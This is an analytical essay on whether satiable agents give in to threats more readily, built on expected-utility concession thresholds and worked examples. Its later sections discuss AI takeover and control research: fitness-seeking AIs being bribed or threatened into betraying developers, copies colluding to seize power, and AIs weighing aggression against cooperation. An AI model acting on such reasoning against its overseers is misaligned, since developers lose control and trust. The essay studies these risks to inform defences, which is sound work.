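# Do satiable agents give in to threats more readily?

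## What a threat is, and what it means to concede readily

An agent here is anything that chooses among outcomes according to preferences, such as a person, a firm, a state or a machine. A satiable agent gets little or no value from having more resources beyond some level. The question is whether that makes it easier or harder to extort.

On one view, satiable agents give in to threats more readily. An agent with more than it needs loses almost nothing by handing some over, so it will do so to remove even a faint risk. Anyone who can foresee this has a reason to threaten the agent.

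On the opposing view, the surplus protects the agent, because the agent loses nothing it cares about if a threatener destroys part of that surplus. The agent can then ignore threats that would frighten someone with endless wants.

Both views depend on how large a loss is, and choosing between them takes something more exact than "almost nothing".

### Threats, demands and defaults

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), writing on the Cuban missile crisis and following the strategist Thomas Schelling, describe a threat as a response rule: if you do that, I will do this. The threatened action hurts both sides, but nobody performs it if the threat works. The threatener still has reason to limit how terrible the action is, because the threat may fail or the action may happen by accident.

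The threatener makes a threat against the target. The demand, d, is what the target must hand over or do to avoid harm. The threatened harm, h, is what the target loses if it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

Extortion differs from ordinary trade in how its outcomes compare with the default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made a threat. According to the Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations*, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave the extorter worse off than either backing down or never making the threat. A shopkeeper who keeps the bread until the customer pays also attaches an unpleasant consequence to refusal, but few people would call that extortion. The sale doesn't meet the conditions, because the customer is better off paying for bread than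 having none.

Tobias Baumann, who studies how conflicts between agents could cause suffering on a very large scale, draws the line in much the same place in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, but he admits that "default" is a vague notion. One candidate is whatever the party would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. By that test, a law that punishes bystanders for failing to help in an emergency is extortion, at least of egoists, yet most people have reason to support such a law. The label matters less to the target's immediate choice than one might expect. Baumann points out that the payoffs in extortion have the same structure as those in ordinary bargaining, where two sides negotiate what one will give the other in return for not doing something that would hurt them both.

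### Three ways of having enough

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When choosing between gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher average number. Here u(x) is the utility of holding x resources. People confuse three properties that this function may have.

The mildest is diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of resources, for example, going from 100 to 400 units of resources adds ten units of utility, and adding the next ten takes another 500. An agent like this is risk-averse in resources, meaning it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. There is no limit to how much utility it can gain, however, because the square root grows without bound.

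An upper limit on utility is a stronger property. The function 1 − e^(−x/k), where x is wealth and k sets how quickly the curve flattens, approaches 1 but never reaches it. An agent with this utility function always prefers more wealth, but beyond a certain level, no amount of extra wealth adds more than a little utility.

A satiable agent has a satiation point, s, beyond which having more adds nothing to its utility. The simplest case is an agent that values each dollar equally up to s and doesn't value any beyond it.

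If extra resources never harm an agent, a satiation point implies an upper limit on the agent's utility. But an agent can have an upper limit without a satiation point, and diminishing returns guarantee neither. An agent can also have a satiation point without diminishing returns below it. For example, an agent that wants exactly $9,000 and holds $2,000 may treat small gambles just as a risk-neutral investor would.

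"Satiable" covers agents that have a satiation point and agents whose utility levels off towards a limit. It excludes the square-root agent, which is risk-averse but whose utility grows without limit. An argument that relies only on risk aversion therefore also applies to many agents that are not satiable. If an agent has a satiation point, its surplus, m, is the amount it holds beyond that point.

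### The concession threshold

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave an early analysis of the target's choice in a 1959 lecture, which RAND published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). He treats blackmail and deterrence as the same activity. The target can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept a refusal or punish it. A payoff matrix shows what each combination of choices is worth to each side.

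Expected utility gives the target's best choice in this set-up. Suppose the target holds w, and suppose that paying ends the matter. If it pays, it ends up with u(w − d) for certain. If it refuses, the threatener punishes with some probability p, which leaves u(w − h), and otherwise the target keeps everything. Refusing is therefore worth

(1 − p) × u(w) + p × u(w − h).

The target prefers to pay when u(w − d) is larger than this. Rearranging, it pays when p is above

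p* = [u(w) − u(w − d)] / [u(w) − u(w − h)].

The concession threshold is the utility the target loses by paying, divided by the utility it loses if the threatener punishes it. The lower the threshold, the more readily the target concedes. If the target would lose as much utility by paying as by being punished, the threshold is 1 and the target has no reason to pay. When the punishment is a harm that doesn't reduce the target's resources, such as an injury, the denominator is the utility lost through that harm.

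The view that satiable agents give in easily is about the numerator of this fraction, while the view that they have little to fear is about the denominator. Both can be true of the same agent, and then neither is enough on its own to predict what the agent will do.

Studies of nuclear crises have long used a similar quantity, called "critical risk". In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Robert Powell tried to give critical risk and the related concept of "resolve" a better basis in game theory. According to O'Neill's *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), Powell's models justify defining resolve as a ratio of utility increments, the same kind of quantity as p*.

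The p in the formula is the target's own estimate. Ellsberg stresses that payoffs and risks are both subjective, and that threats are inherently implausible because carrying them out would also hurt the threatener. He lists four ways the threatener can still get p above the threshold. The threatener can make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit that is lost by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational. Actually being irrational also works.

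A weak threat can also succeed if the threshold is low enough. Tim Harford's piece on Ellsberg's lecture, republished by InvestSMART as *The art of blackmail* (2013), describes a case from December 1958. An elderly woman walked into a bank, put a glass of clear liquid on the counter and passed the teller a note saying it was acid. The teller could have reasoned that the woman would gain nothing by throwing it except a longer prison sentence, but handed over a bag of money. When police arrested the woman at a later robbery, the glass held tap water.

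The robber was probably unlikely to throw the acid, but the money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost almost nothing by handing it over and risked acid in the face by refusing. Banks responded with locks and alarms that staff could not override, so tellers no longer had the option of paying. There is no reason to think the teller was satiated. Caring little about the particular thing demanded is enough to give a target a very low threshold for conceding.

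One questionable assumption in the formula is that the threatener won't do the harm once paid. If they might do it anyway, paying gives less protection, so the threshold for paying rises.

The other is that p comes from outside the model. O'Neill objects that in Ellsberg's 1961 work on deterrence and several other writings of the period, the decision-maker maximises an expectation against assumed probabilities, using mathematics that had been available for centuries, whereas the point of game theory was to deduce what the adversary would do from the adversary's own incentives. The objection has some force here because, as O'Neill notes, credibility is all or nothing in the most straightforward game models, where a threat works only if carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. The target then faces a p of either 0 or 1, so a target with a threshold of 0.01 behaves identically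 to one with a threshold of 0.9, conceding if the threat is credible and refusing otherwise. How readily an agent concedes, in the sense of p*, makes a difference only when the agent is unsure what the threatener will do.

### Alice, Bob and Baumann's three ratios

Baumann works through a small example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob gives her $1,000.

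Baumann measures the situation with three ratios:

- r1 is what the threatener gains if the target pays, divided by what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. For Alice it is 1,000/500, or 2.
- r2 is what the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss it would suffer if the threatener punished it instead. Paying costs Bob $1,000 and leaves him $9,000 that the button would destroy, so r2 is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
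- t is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener of inflicting it, which is 10,000/500, or 20.

His rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if all three ratios are favourable, with r1 above 1, r2 below 1 and t above 1.

Of the three, only r2 describes the choice Bob faces once Alice has made her demand. It can be converted to the concession threshold with the formula p* = r2/(1 + r2). For Bob this is 0.11/1.11, or about 0.1. Dividing the $1,000 he loses by paying by the $10,000 he loses if Alice presses the button gives the same answer. Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she will press it if he refuses is above one in ten. Baumann's condition that r2 be below 1 is equivalent to a threshold below one half.

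The table gives the ratios and the threshold for the original case and for some variations, most of them Baumann's own.

| Case | r1 | r2 | t | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Pressing costs Alice all her money | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 0.90 |
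| Bob can strike back | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 0.09 |

If pressing the button becomes worse for Alice, Bob's threshold stays at 0.1, but his estimate of p should change because she now has more reason to back down.

The $10 case most resembles that of a satiable agent with a large surplus, because the target barely notices the payment. Bob would pay at a risk of one in a thousand. But Alice now gains only $10 if he pays, and loses $500 if she presses the button. If she is certain to press it whenever Bob refuses, the threat is profitable on average only when the chance that he pays is above 1/(1 + r1). That threshold was about 33% in the original example and is 98% here. So a target can be extremely willing to pay and still not be worth threatening, if it is that willing only when the demand is small.

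In the last row, from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to use it if she uses hers. This makes the threat much less attractive to Alice, but it also lowers Bob's threshold slightly (if we let him go into debt), because refusing now exposes him to a loss of $11,000. So a measure that discourages threats can also make the target slightly more willing to give in to any that are still made.

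The third ratio, t, has weaker support than the other two. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argues that the harm a threat would do to the threatener need not make a critical difference, provided the target believes the threat. Baumann partly agrees. He thinks a threat that would make Alice lose everything would probably fail, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to it. There is also a measurement problem, which affects the whole debate about satiable agents.

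### "It loses little" compared with what?

Utility numbers have no natural zero or unit, so multiplying all of Bob's utilities by five and adding three gives numbers that describe the same preferences. The threshold doesn't change, because the added three cancels out of each difference and the five cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction. r1 and r2 don't change either, since each compares two losses or gains within one person. But t divides Bob's loss by Alice's, so the same rescaling turns a t of 20 into a t of 100 although nothing about either of them has changed. In the example, t makes sense only because Alice and Bob value each dollar the same.

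The claim that a satiable agent "loses almost nothing" by conceding has the same defect. Suppose an agent's utility runs from 0 to 1 and conceding would lower it by 0.0001. If the threatened harm would lower it by 0.1, the threshold is one in a thousand, so the agent concedes even when the threat is very unlikely to be carried out. If the harm would also lower it by only 0.0001, the threshold is 1 and the agent has no reason to concede. The size of the loss from conceding depends on the chosen scale, so it can't show how readily an agent concedes unless it is compared with the loss the same agent would suffer from the threatened harm.

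The formula also has to use utilities, not dollars. If Bob valued money by its square root, the same demand and button would halve his threshold to about 0.05. He would still not be satiable. His threshold would be lower because he would be risk-averse and the threat is to take everything he has.

### Three meanings of "more readily"

Saying that one agent gives in more readily than another may mean that it does so at a lower probability of punishment. For a given demand and harm, p* measures readiness in this sense.

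Or they may mean that, at a given probability of the threat being carried out, it pays larger demands. If Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Alice will press the button, he will pay anything up to $3,000. The two meanings often rank agents the same way, but not always, and satiable agents provide the clearest exceptions. Suppose someone has $10,000, needs exactly $6,000 for an operation, and has no other use for money. This person will pay Alice $4,000 to remove even the slightest risk, but will refuse to pay $5,000 at any probability short of certainty, because paying would also rule out the operation. Bob, who values every dollar, would pay the $5,000 once the risk was above one half. Bob is therefore harder to extort than this person when the demand is $4,000, but easier when it is $5,000.

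In the remaining sense, an agent concedes more readily if it concedes more often over time. This depends on how it responds to each threat and on how many threats it receives. The number of threats depends in turn on what threateners expect to gain, what they would lose by following through, and whether conceding once brings further threats. The agent's threshold for conceding to a single threat doesn't account for these factors, so an agent with a very low threshold may never concede if it owns nothing that a threatener wants.

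## The case that satiable agents give in easily

Suppose an agent has nearly as much as it can use, and someone threatens to destroy a lot of it unless the agent hands over a little. The agent would hardly miss a little, but losing a lot would leave it short of things it cares about much more. It therefore has reason to give in even if it thinks the threatener is probably bluffing.

This argument's only assumption about the agent's utility is that each unit lost reduces it by more than the one before. That is enough to show that the agent concedes more readily than one that values every unit equally. The difference can be very large when the agent is close to its satiation point.

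### Paying as a kind of insurance

For an agent that values every unit equally, as Bob did, the concession threshold is d/h, which is 0.1 when the demand is for 10 units and the threat is to destroy 100.

Now take an agent for which each unit lost hurts more than the last, and imagine it losing h units one at a time. The first d units are the ones it misses least. If d is smaller than h, the average utility lost per unit over those first d units is therefore lower than the average over all h:

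[u(w) − u(w − d)] / d < [u(w) − u(w − h)] / h.

Multiplying both sides by d and dividing by u(w) − u(w − h) turns the left side into the concession threshold, so

p* < d/h.

The two are equal if utility is a straight line over the whole range, so in general the threshold is at most d/h.

Giving in to a threat is a bit like buying insurance. If a threat to destroy 100 units has a 5% chance of being carried out, an agent that refuses loses 5 units on average. An agent that values every unit equally would hand over up to 5 units to remove the risk, and a risk-averse agent would hand over more. Homeowners likewise pay premiums that exceed the average claim, because a fire could ruin them.

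The argument so far applies to every agent that is risk-averse in resources, including the square-root agent, which is not satiable. For agents that value each extra unit more than the one before, the inequality is reversed. An online essay, *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, describes an agent whose utility doubles with every unit it gains. Handing over 10 units would reduce this agent's utility to about a thousandth of what it was. If it faced the same demand for 10 units and the same threat to destroy 100, it would refuse unless it was more than 99.9% sure that the threat would be carried out.

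In the essay's story, such an agent has taken over the world except for one townhouse. The owner has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe and will set it off if the agent tries anything. The agent attacks anyway, although its plan has a one-in-eighty-billion chance of working, because the extra space would multiply its utility by an astronomical factor. The essay contrasts this with risk-averse agents, who "mind less having to share". That remark is about making plans together, not extortion, but the inequality shows that it also holds for sharing under threat.

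### Close to the satiation point

A simple utility function shows how much satiation adds. Let utility be −(s − w)² when the agent's wealth w is below the satiation point s, and zero otherwise. Let g = s − w be the gap. The next unit of wealth is worth about 200 units of utility when the gap is 100, about 20 when the gap is 10, and nothing at the satiation point.

An agent that pays d widens its gap from g to g + d. Its loss is (g + d)² − g², which simplifies to d(d + 2g). By the same steps, it loses h(h + 2g) if the threatener punishes it. The threshold is therefore

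p* = d(d + 2g) / [h(h + 2g)].

This threshold is d/h multiplied by (d + 2g)/(h + 2g). When the gap g is very large, the second fraction is close to 1, and the agent behaves like one that values every unit equally. As the gap closes, the second fraction shrinks, reaching d/h at the satiation point, where the threshold is (d/h)².

The table shows the result for a demand of 10 and a threatened harm of 100. The last column gives the largest demand the agent would meet if it put the chance of punishment at 1%.

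| Gap | Utility lost by paying 10 | Utility lost if punished | p* | Most it pays at a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit valued equally | 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 20,100 | 210,000 | 0.096 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2,100 | 30,000 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 300 | 12,000 | 0.025 | 4.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

Most of the change happens when the gap is small compared with the threatened harm. An agent that is 1,000 units short of satiation is almost indifferent to risk when the threat is to destroy 100 units. If the threat is to destroy 10,000 and the demand is for 1,000, the same agent has a threshold of 0.025. Whether an agent counts as "nearly satiated" in this argument therefore depends on how much the threatener can destroy.

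### What a faint threat can extract

A satiable agent also pays amounts larger than the $10 Alice demands. Its low threshold would be of little use to a threatener if it applied only to such trivial demands.

Suppose a threat to destroy h units has probability p of being carried out. An agent at its satiation point will hand over d units to avoid it as long as d² is less than p × h². The most it will hand over is therefore h√p units, whereas an agent that values every unit equally will hand over at most hp. If the threat is to destroy 100 units and has a 1% chance of being carried out, the satiable agent will hand over up to 10 units and the other agent up to 1.

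The satiated agent's limit is higher by a factor of 1/√p, so the difference is proportionally greatest for the least believable threats. At a 25% risk, it will give up 50 units where the other agent gives up 25, or twice as much. At a risk of one in ten thousand, it will give up 1 unit where the other gives up a hundredth of a unit. The square root comes from the quadratic utility function, and other utility functions give different amounts.

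Suppose Bob's satiation point is exactly the $10,000 he owns, and his utility below that is quadratic. If he thinks there is a 1% chance that Alice will press her button, he will pay up to $1,000, the amount she originally asked for. If he valued every dollar equally, he would pay at most $100 at that risk. Alice therefore has much less need to convince a satiable Bob that she would carry out her threat.

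The effect is even larger if the threatener can do something other than destroy resources. Suppose the threat is an injury that would reduce the agent's utility by 10,000 units however wealthy it was. Closing the gap from 100 to 0 makes paying 10 units much less bad for the agent but leaves the injury just as bad, so the threshold falls from 0.21 to 0.01. When the threat was to destroy resources, the threshold fell only from 0.07 to 0.01.

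If the threatener instead demands an act the agent dislikes, having plenty of resources doesn't make the act any more pleasant. Suppose the act would cost the agent 300 units of utility and the threat is again to destroy 100 units of resources. The threshold rises from 300/30,000, or 0.01, when the gap is 100 to 300/10,000, or 0.03, when the gap is 0, so being closer to satiation makes this agent harder to extort. The argument therefore works best when the threatener asks for something the agent has plenty of or never cared about.

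### What if the threatened loss is small too?

The obvious objection is again about scale: the threatened loss may be as small as what the agent would lose by giving in. Some threats clearly fail for this reason. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions to a language model on which threats to ignore. In one example, a defendant threatens to step on a prosecutor's toe unless the prosecutor drops the case. In another, a protester threatens to stop watering some houseplants unless a manufacturer stops making a product. The prosecutor would lose far more by giving in than by having a sore toe, and the manufacturer would lose nothing if the plants died.

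The objection is right that a satiable agent has less to lose from the punishment as well as from paying. In the quadratic example, closing the gap from 100 to 0 cuts the utility the agent would lose to the punishment to a third, from 30,000 to 10,000. But it cuts the utility the agent would lose by paying to less than a twentieth, from 2,100 to 100. Because the loss from paying shrinks by a larger proportion, the agent becomes more willing to pay.

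The threatened harm also does not have to be large in absolute terms, because the threshold at the satiation point depends only on d/h. The threshold is 0.01 both for an agent that must give up 1 unit to avoid losing 10 and for one that must give up 10 to avoid losing 100. Satiation lowers the threshold only slightly when the demand is nearly as large as the harm. If the threatener demands 9 units and threatens to destroy 10, the threshold is 0.81 at the satiation point and 0.9 for an agent that values every unit equally.

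All of this holds only if the punishment would take the agent below its satiation point. An agent with a surplus bigger than both the demand and the threatened loss would lose nothing whether it gave in or refused, and in that case the objection succeeds completely.

### Agents that are cheap to win over

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. The version above combines the ordinary economics of risk aversion with an idea from writing about AI, that it takes little to influence an agent with modest wants. That writing is mostly about bribes rather than threats.

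In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) treated the ease of influencing such agents as something to aim for. He wanted a fallback in case people couldn't work out how to give a superintelligent AI good values. He proposed making the AI want other AIs, elsewhere in the universe, to build a "cookie", a small object such as a particular one-megabyte file. Our AI couldn't make the distant cookies itself, but the others could make them using almost no resources. In return, our AI would give them some influence over what it did, and some of them might have values friendly to humans. The two sides would never communicate. Each would act on its prediction of what the other would do, which is known as acausal trade.

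Bostrom writes that such an AI would be "cheap for other AIs to trade with". He imagines an AI that mostly wants paperclips, controls a hundred billion galaxies, and gives cookies a modest weight of 0.1. He says it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to get another 1% of the distant AIs to build a cookie. His formula actually gives about a hundred million, since the AI would give up 0.1 × 0.01, or a thousandth, of what it has. Either way, it would hand over an enormous amount for something its trading partners could make with almost no resources.

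*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the danger in being so easy to satisfy. A fitness-seeking AI mainly wants to do well in training and evaluation, for example by getting a high score on its current task. Many such AIs would be satisfied with very little, which makes them safer in some ways because their developers can simply give them what they want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes a similar advantage in risk-averse AIs, since people could buy their cooperation with small payments.

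But an adversary, human or AI, could make the same offer, promising a fitness-seeking AI a high score later if it helps the adversary take power from the developers now. Redwood Research suggests that AIs could come to work together against people in this way. Most copies of an AI might care only about their own scores, but an occasional copy with bigger ambitions could promise to reward the others for their help. The others would have reason to believe the promise as long as a takeover looked possible, because the winner would have to give up so little to keep it.

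The adversary might not have to contact the AI to influence it. Whoever ends up in power could later reward AIs that had helped, and an AI that expected this might start helping in advance. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) also considers an AI that believes it is already in a simulation run by a future AI that has taken over. If it thinks the simulation exists to reward helpful behaviour, it has a reason to help that future AI. *Fitness-Seekers* describes this kind of influence as plausible but quite uncertain, and its whole analysis as speculative. It reports no experiment in which an AI responded to such an incentive.

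### From bribes to threats

The manipulation section of *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses promises and rewards throughout. It doesn't say that these AIs would give in to threats, so it supports that case only to the extent that its reasoning also applies to threats.

Part of this carries over well to an AI that cares only about its score. The adversary wants the AI to betray its developers, and like the bank teller, the AI has no objection to that in itself. If it loses nothing by complying, its concession threshold is zero, and the slightest risk of a lower score is enough to make it comply. The developers can make complying worse for the AI by taking something away if they catch it helping an adversary.

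It is less clear whether the AI would believe the threat. If the adversary can't take power without this particular AI's help, it can't credibly threaten to punish a refusal after winning, because it won't win if the AI refuses. It can still credibly promise a reward, because it may win if the AI helps and then be able to deliver it. The threat is credible only if the adversary might win without that AI. This is more likely when there are many copies of the AI and no single one makes much difference, so that each could fear being on the losing side if it refused. Redwood Research's story about ambitious copies recruiting the rest is an example.

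Threats also require an agent that has something to lose, while bribes appeal to an agent that lacks something it wants. The same agent can ignore a threat and still accept a bribe. The agent whose utility doubles with each unit ignored a bomb that would destroy everything it had built. But as a commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* pointed out, it would gladly have accepted a lottery with slightly better odds of winning the townhouse, and would have agreed to shut itself down if it lost.

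This matters for the remedy that Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) recommends, in which developers would give an AI nearly everything it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as they didn't catch it undermining their control. The piece draws a comparison with a hungry dog, which may do what its trainer asks to get food but is less helpful if it can find food elsewhere. An AI that already had what it wanted would be harder for adversaries to win over.

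Satiability is a good defense against bribes, but it may make threats more effective. In the piece's example, an AI called Alex wouldn't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything that carried more than a 1% chance of getting 0. On a utility scale where a reward of 0 is worth 0 and the best outcome anyone could offer is worth 1, the guaranteed reward is therefore worth 0.99 to Alex. A bribe can add at most 0.01 to Alex's utility, while cutting the reward to 0 would take away 0.99. A threat with a 1% chance of being carried out therefore gives Alex almost as much reason to comply as a guaranteed payment of the largest possible bribe.

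The adversary would have to be able to take the reward away, which may be harder than offering a new one because the developers provide the existing reward. The 99% figure is also invented for the example, and a motivation as specific as Alex's is unlikely to arise naturally, according to the piece. When Mallen tried to find out what Claude Opus 4.6 would accept in this kind of deal, the model mostly answered that it had no such preferences. In one of two attempts, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity.

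## The case that satiable agents have little a threatener can take

The opposing view holds that satiable agents make poor targets for four reasons. An agent can lose part of a surplus without being worse off. An agent that needs little takes few resources to restore after a loss. It has no reason to build up the kind of wealth that attracts extortion. And if it already has what it wants, an adversary can offer it little more.

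Much of the published support comes from work on whether AIs will cooperate with people or try to take power from them. Steve Omohundro had argued that AIs with almost any goal would want to protect themselves and acquire resources. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that these drives are less dangerous in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of doing so, because it is less likely to win a conflict and has less reason to prefer conflict to cooperation. Shulman suggested that if people can't build robustly safe AIs, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs that few resources would satiate, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression.

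Redwood Research's 2026 proposal to grant AIs the preferences that take few resources to satisfy is also about cooperation and takeover. Any conclusion about extortion is an inference from these works.

### Losses inside a surplus

Suppose Bob has $25,000, needs $10,000 and gets nothing from the rest. Alice demands $1,000 and threatens to press a button that destroys $12,000 of his money. If she presses it, he still has $13,000, so he has no reason to pay her even if he is certain she will. If he valued every dollar equally, he would pay once he thought the chance of her pressing it was above one in twelve.

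The satiable Bob has no reason to refuse either, because he wouldn't miss the $1,000. His choice will depend on something other than his desire for money, such as how much he dislikes being bullied.

The claim also assumes that Alice's button is fixed, but a threatener chooses what to threaten. If she can find a button that destroys $20,000, pressing it would leave Bob $5,000 short of what he needs. So a surplus protects an agent by making a threat have to be bigger to hurt it, and how much that helps depends on how hard bigger threats are to make. An arsonist who can burn down one warehouse may be unable to burn down five, but a hacker who can delete one file can often delete them all.

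### Cheap repairs

Now suppose Bob has $1 million, still needs only $10,000, and loses everything. A friend could make him as well off as before by giving him $10,000, or 1% of the loss. If Bob valued every dollar equally, the friend would have to give him the full million. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes a similar point about moral views that are easy to satiate. For many such views, a small share of the resources in the cosmos might be enough to create a future close to the best possible by that view's standards.

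Someone could therefore afford to guarantee a satiable agent against losses that would be ruinous to insure for other agents. Whether this makes the agent less willing to pay a threatener depends on how far it trusts the guarantee. If it thinks the guarantor will make good the damage with probability q, then refusing exposes it to only 1 − q of the loss on average. Its threshold rises from p* to

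p* / (1 − q).

In the quadratic example, an agent at its satiation point would pay 10 units to avert a 1% chance of losing 100. If it thinks a guarantee against that loss is 90% reliable, it would pay only if the threat had at least a 10% chance of being carried out, the same threshold as for an uninsured agent that values every unit equally. If it thinks the guarantee is 99% reliable, the threshold rises to 100% and it no longer has a reason to pay.

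Returning only part of the loss raises the threshold less. A guarantor who was certain to return 50 of the 100 units would raise it only to 4%, because being 50 units short is still 25 times as bad for this agent as being 10 short. Returning 90 would raise it to 100%.

The guarantee also has to cover the damage from a threat that is carried out, not the payment to the threatener. If the guarantor refunds whatever the agent hands over, the agent loses nothing by paying, so even the slightest threat is enough to make it give in.

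Getting AIs to trust a promise of repair is likely to be the hard part. Redwood Research points out that developers have so much control over what an AI believes that it could reasonably suspect them of planting any given belief. It may be especially doubtful of a promise if the developers will soon stop needing its trust. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, which proposes paying AIs that cooperate, suggests ways to make such promises more believable. Developers could put them in writing, set money aside, and find and pay some early AIs that cooperated when they could have defected. These suggestions are about rewards for cooperation, but AIs would have the same doubts about a promise to repair the damage from a threat, and developers could address them in the same ways.

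Some damage is also beyond repair. Redwood Research mentions an AI that might want people to store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) permanently. A spare copy in a safe place would protect this AI from a threat to delete the original, but no payment could help it once someone had deleted every copy.

### Little worth extorting

The claim about wealth concerns whether anyone would bother to threaten a satiable agent. If Bob owned only $100, Alice would have little to gain from threatening him, as with the $10 demand, and she would still lose $500 by pressing the button.

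An agent with modest wants can make itself an unattractive target without giving up much that it values. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that potential targets accumulate resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, instead of flexible ones such as money. He also considers what would happen if ten people had $1,000 each instead of Bob having $10,000. A threatener would gain less from each person and might still face retaliation from all ten, but could extort them one at a time if they didn't coordinate.

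Satiable agents may not hold so little, however. An agent that wants to be sure of having enough tomorrow has a reason to keep a reserve today, and the possibility of threats makes that reason stronger. But the same agent can't be protected both by a large surplus and by having nothing worth taking. The Bob with $25,000 is safe from a $12,000 button but has $15,000 that Alice could take without hurting him. If he held exactly $10,000, she would have less to take, but any loss would hurt him.

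People who could easily meet their personal wants still seem to keep most of their remaining money, so a threatener would have plenty to take. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total wealth of the world's billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Some may plan to give later, and others want control of a company or have unlimited wants.

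A threatener may also want something the agent doesn't own, just as the robber wanted the bank's money rather than the teller's. An AI with few wants may still have access to its developer's code and computers.

### An agent that already has what it wants

The fourth claim has the most detailed support, because Redwood Research describes how to find out what would satisfy an AI. Developers start with a task like those the AI will do in deployment. They set a neutral outcome, such as no payment or the average reward over the last 10,000 training steps, and choose a fraction close to 1, such as 0.99.

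The developers then look for a cheap payment, S, that makes the AI roughly indifferent between two options. One is to receive S for certain, perhaps with a bonus for doing the task well. The other is a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the AI wants most and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. If the AI prefers the gamble, S is too small. They repeat this for other tasks, since a coding task may call for a different payment from a conversation. Once the AI is in use, they give it S every time unless they catch it undermining their control.

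The certain payment stands for cooperation and the gamble for subversion. An AI whose only wants are easy to satisfy shouldn't try to seize power unless it thinks its chance of success is higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. If it is 90% confident of being paid, it needs a chance of success above 89%. If it is only 50% confident, it needs a chance of just under 50%. Redwood Research warns that an AI may treat the odds in an artificial lottery differently from uncertainty about its own abilities, and that today's AIs seem prone to overconfidence.

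Shulman's account of when an AI would turn to aggression has the same shape. The AI compares its expected utility from cooperating with its expected utility from aggression, counting both success and failure. If P is the chance of success, it has reason to attack when

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation).

Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If cooperation is worth 0.1, the AI attacks when its chance of success is above 10%, but if cooperation is worth 0.99, it attacks only when that chance is above 99%.

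The reasoning extends to an adversary's offers, but trust matters even more there. In *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an AI cooperates with humans if

U(H) × p > [U(T) − U(H)] × δ + U(R) × (1 − p).

Here U(H) is the value to the AI of what humans will give it, and p is the chance that humans stay in control. U(T) is the value to the AI of an AI takeover, and δ is how much its defection would raise the chance of that takeover. U(R) is the value to the AI of what rival AIs will give it in return for its help.

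According to the proposal, some AIs might be fully satisfied by a trillion dollars, or perhaps a trillion trillion. Such an AI would have nothing more to gain from a takeover itself, so U(T) equals U(H) and the term with δ disappears. The rivals' offer remains, and if it would also satisfy the AI completely, the AI cooperates with humans only if p is above one half. Neither side can win it over by offering more, so it sides with whoever seems more likely to be able to pay.

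The claim also depends on the agent being satiable as a whole. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious in ways its developers never intended. Once the developers had satisfied the first group, the ambitious motives would drive most of its behavior, although it would still be very reluctant to get caught and lose what the developers were giving it.

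### Having enough and still being afraid

The argument so far is about how much more an agent could gain. A threat depends on how much worse off the agent could become, and having enough doesn't limit that. A retired woman with a paid-off house and a good pension may have no use for another dollar and still dread an injury to her grandchild. Suppose having enough is worth 1 to her, losing everything she owns is worth 0, and the injury is worth −99. She would give up money she doesn't need to remove any risk of the injury, and everything she owns to remove a risk above 1%.

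This is the main objection to the view, and it also applies to Redwood Research's procedure. The experiment measures the AI's preferences between a neutral outcome and the best cheap one. Call these 0 and 1, so that S is worth 0.99. Suppose an adversary wants the AI to do something that would certainly make it lose this payment. If the worst the adversary can do is leave the AI with the neutral outcome, the AI would lose 0.99 either way and has no reason to comply. But if the adversary can bring about an outcome worth −100, the AI could lose 100.99 by refusing, and its threshold for complying is just under 1%. The experiment would find the same S in both cases.

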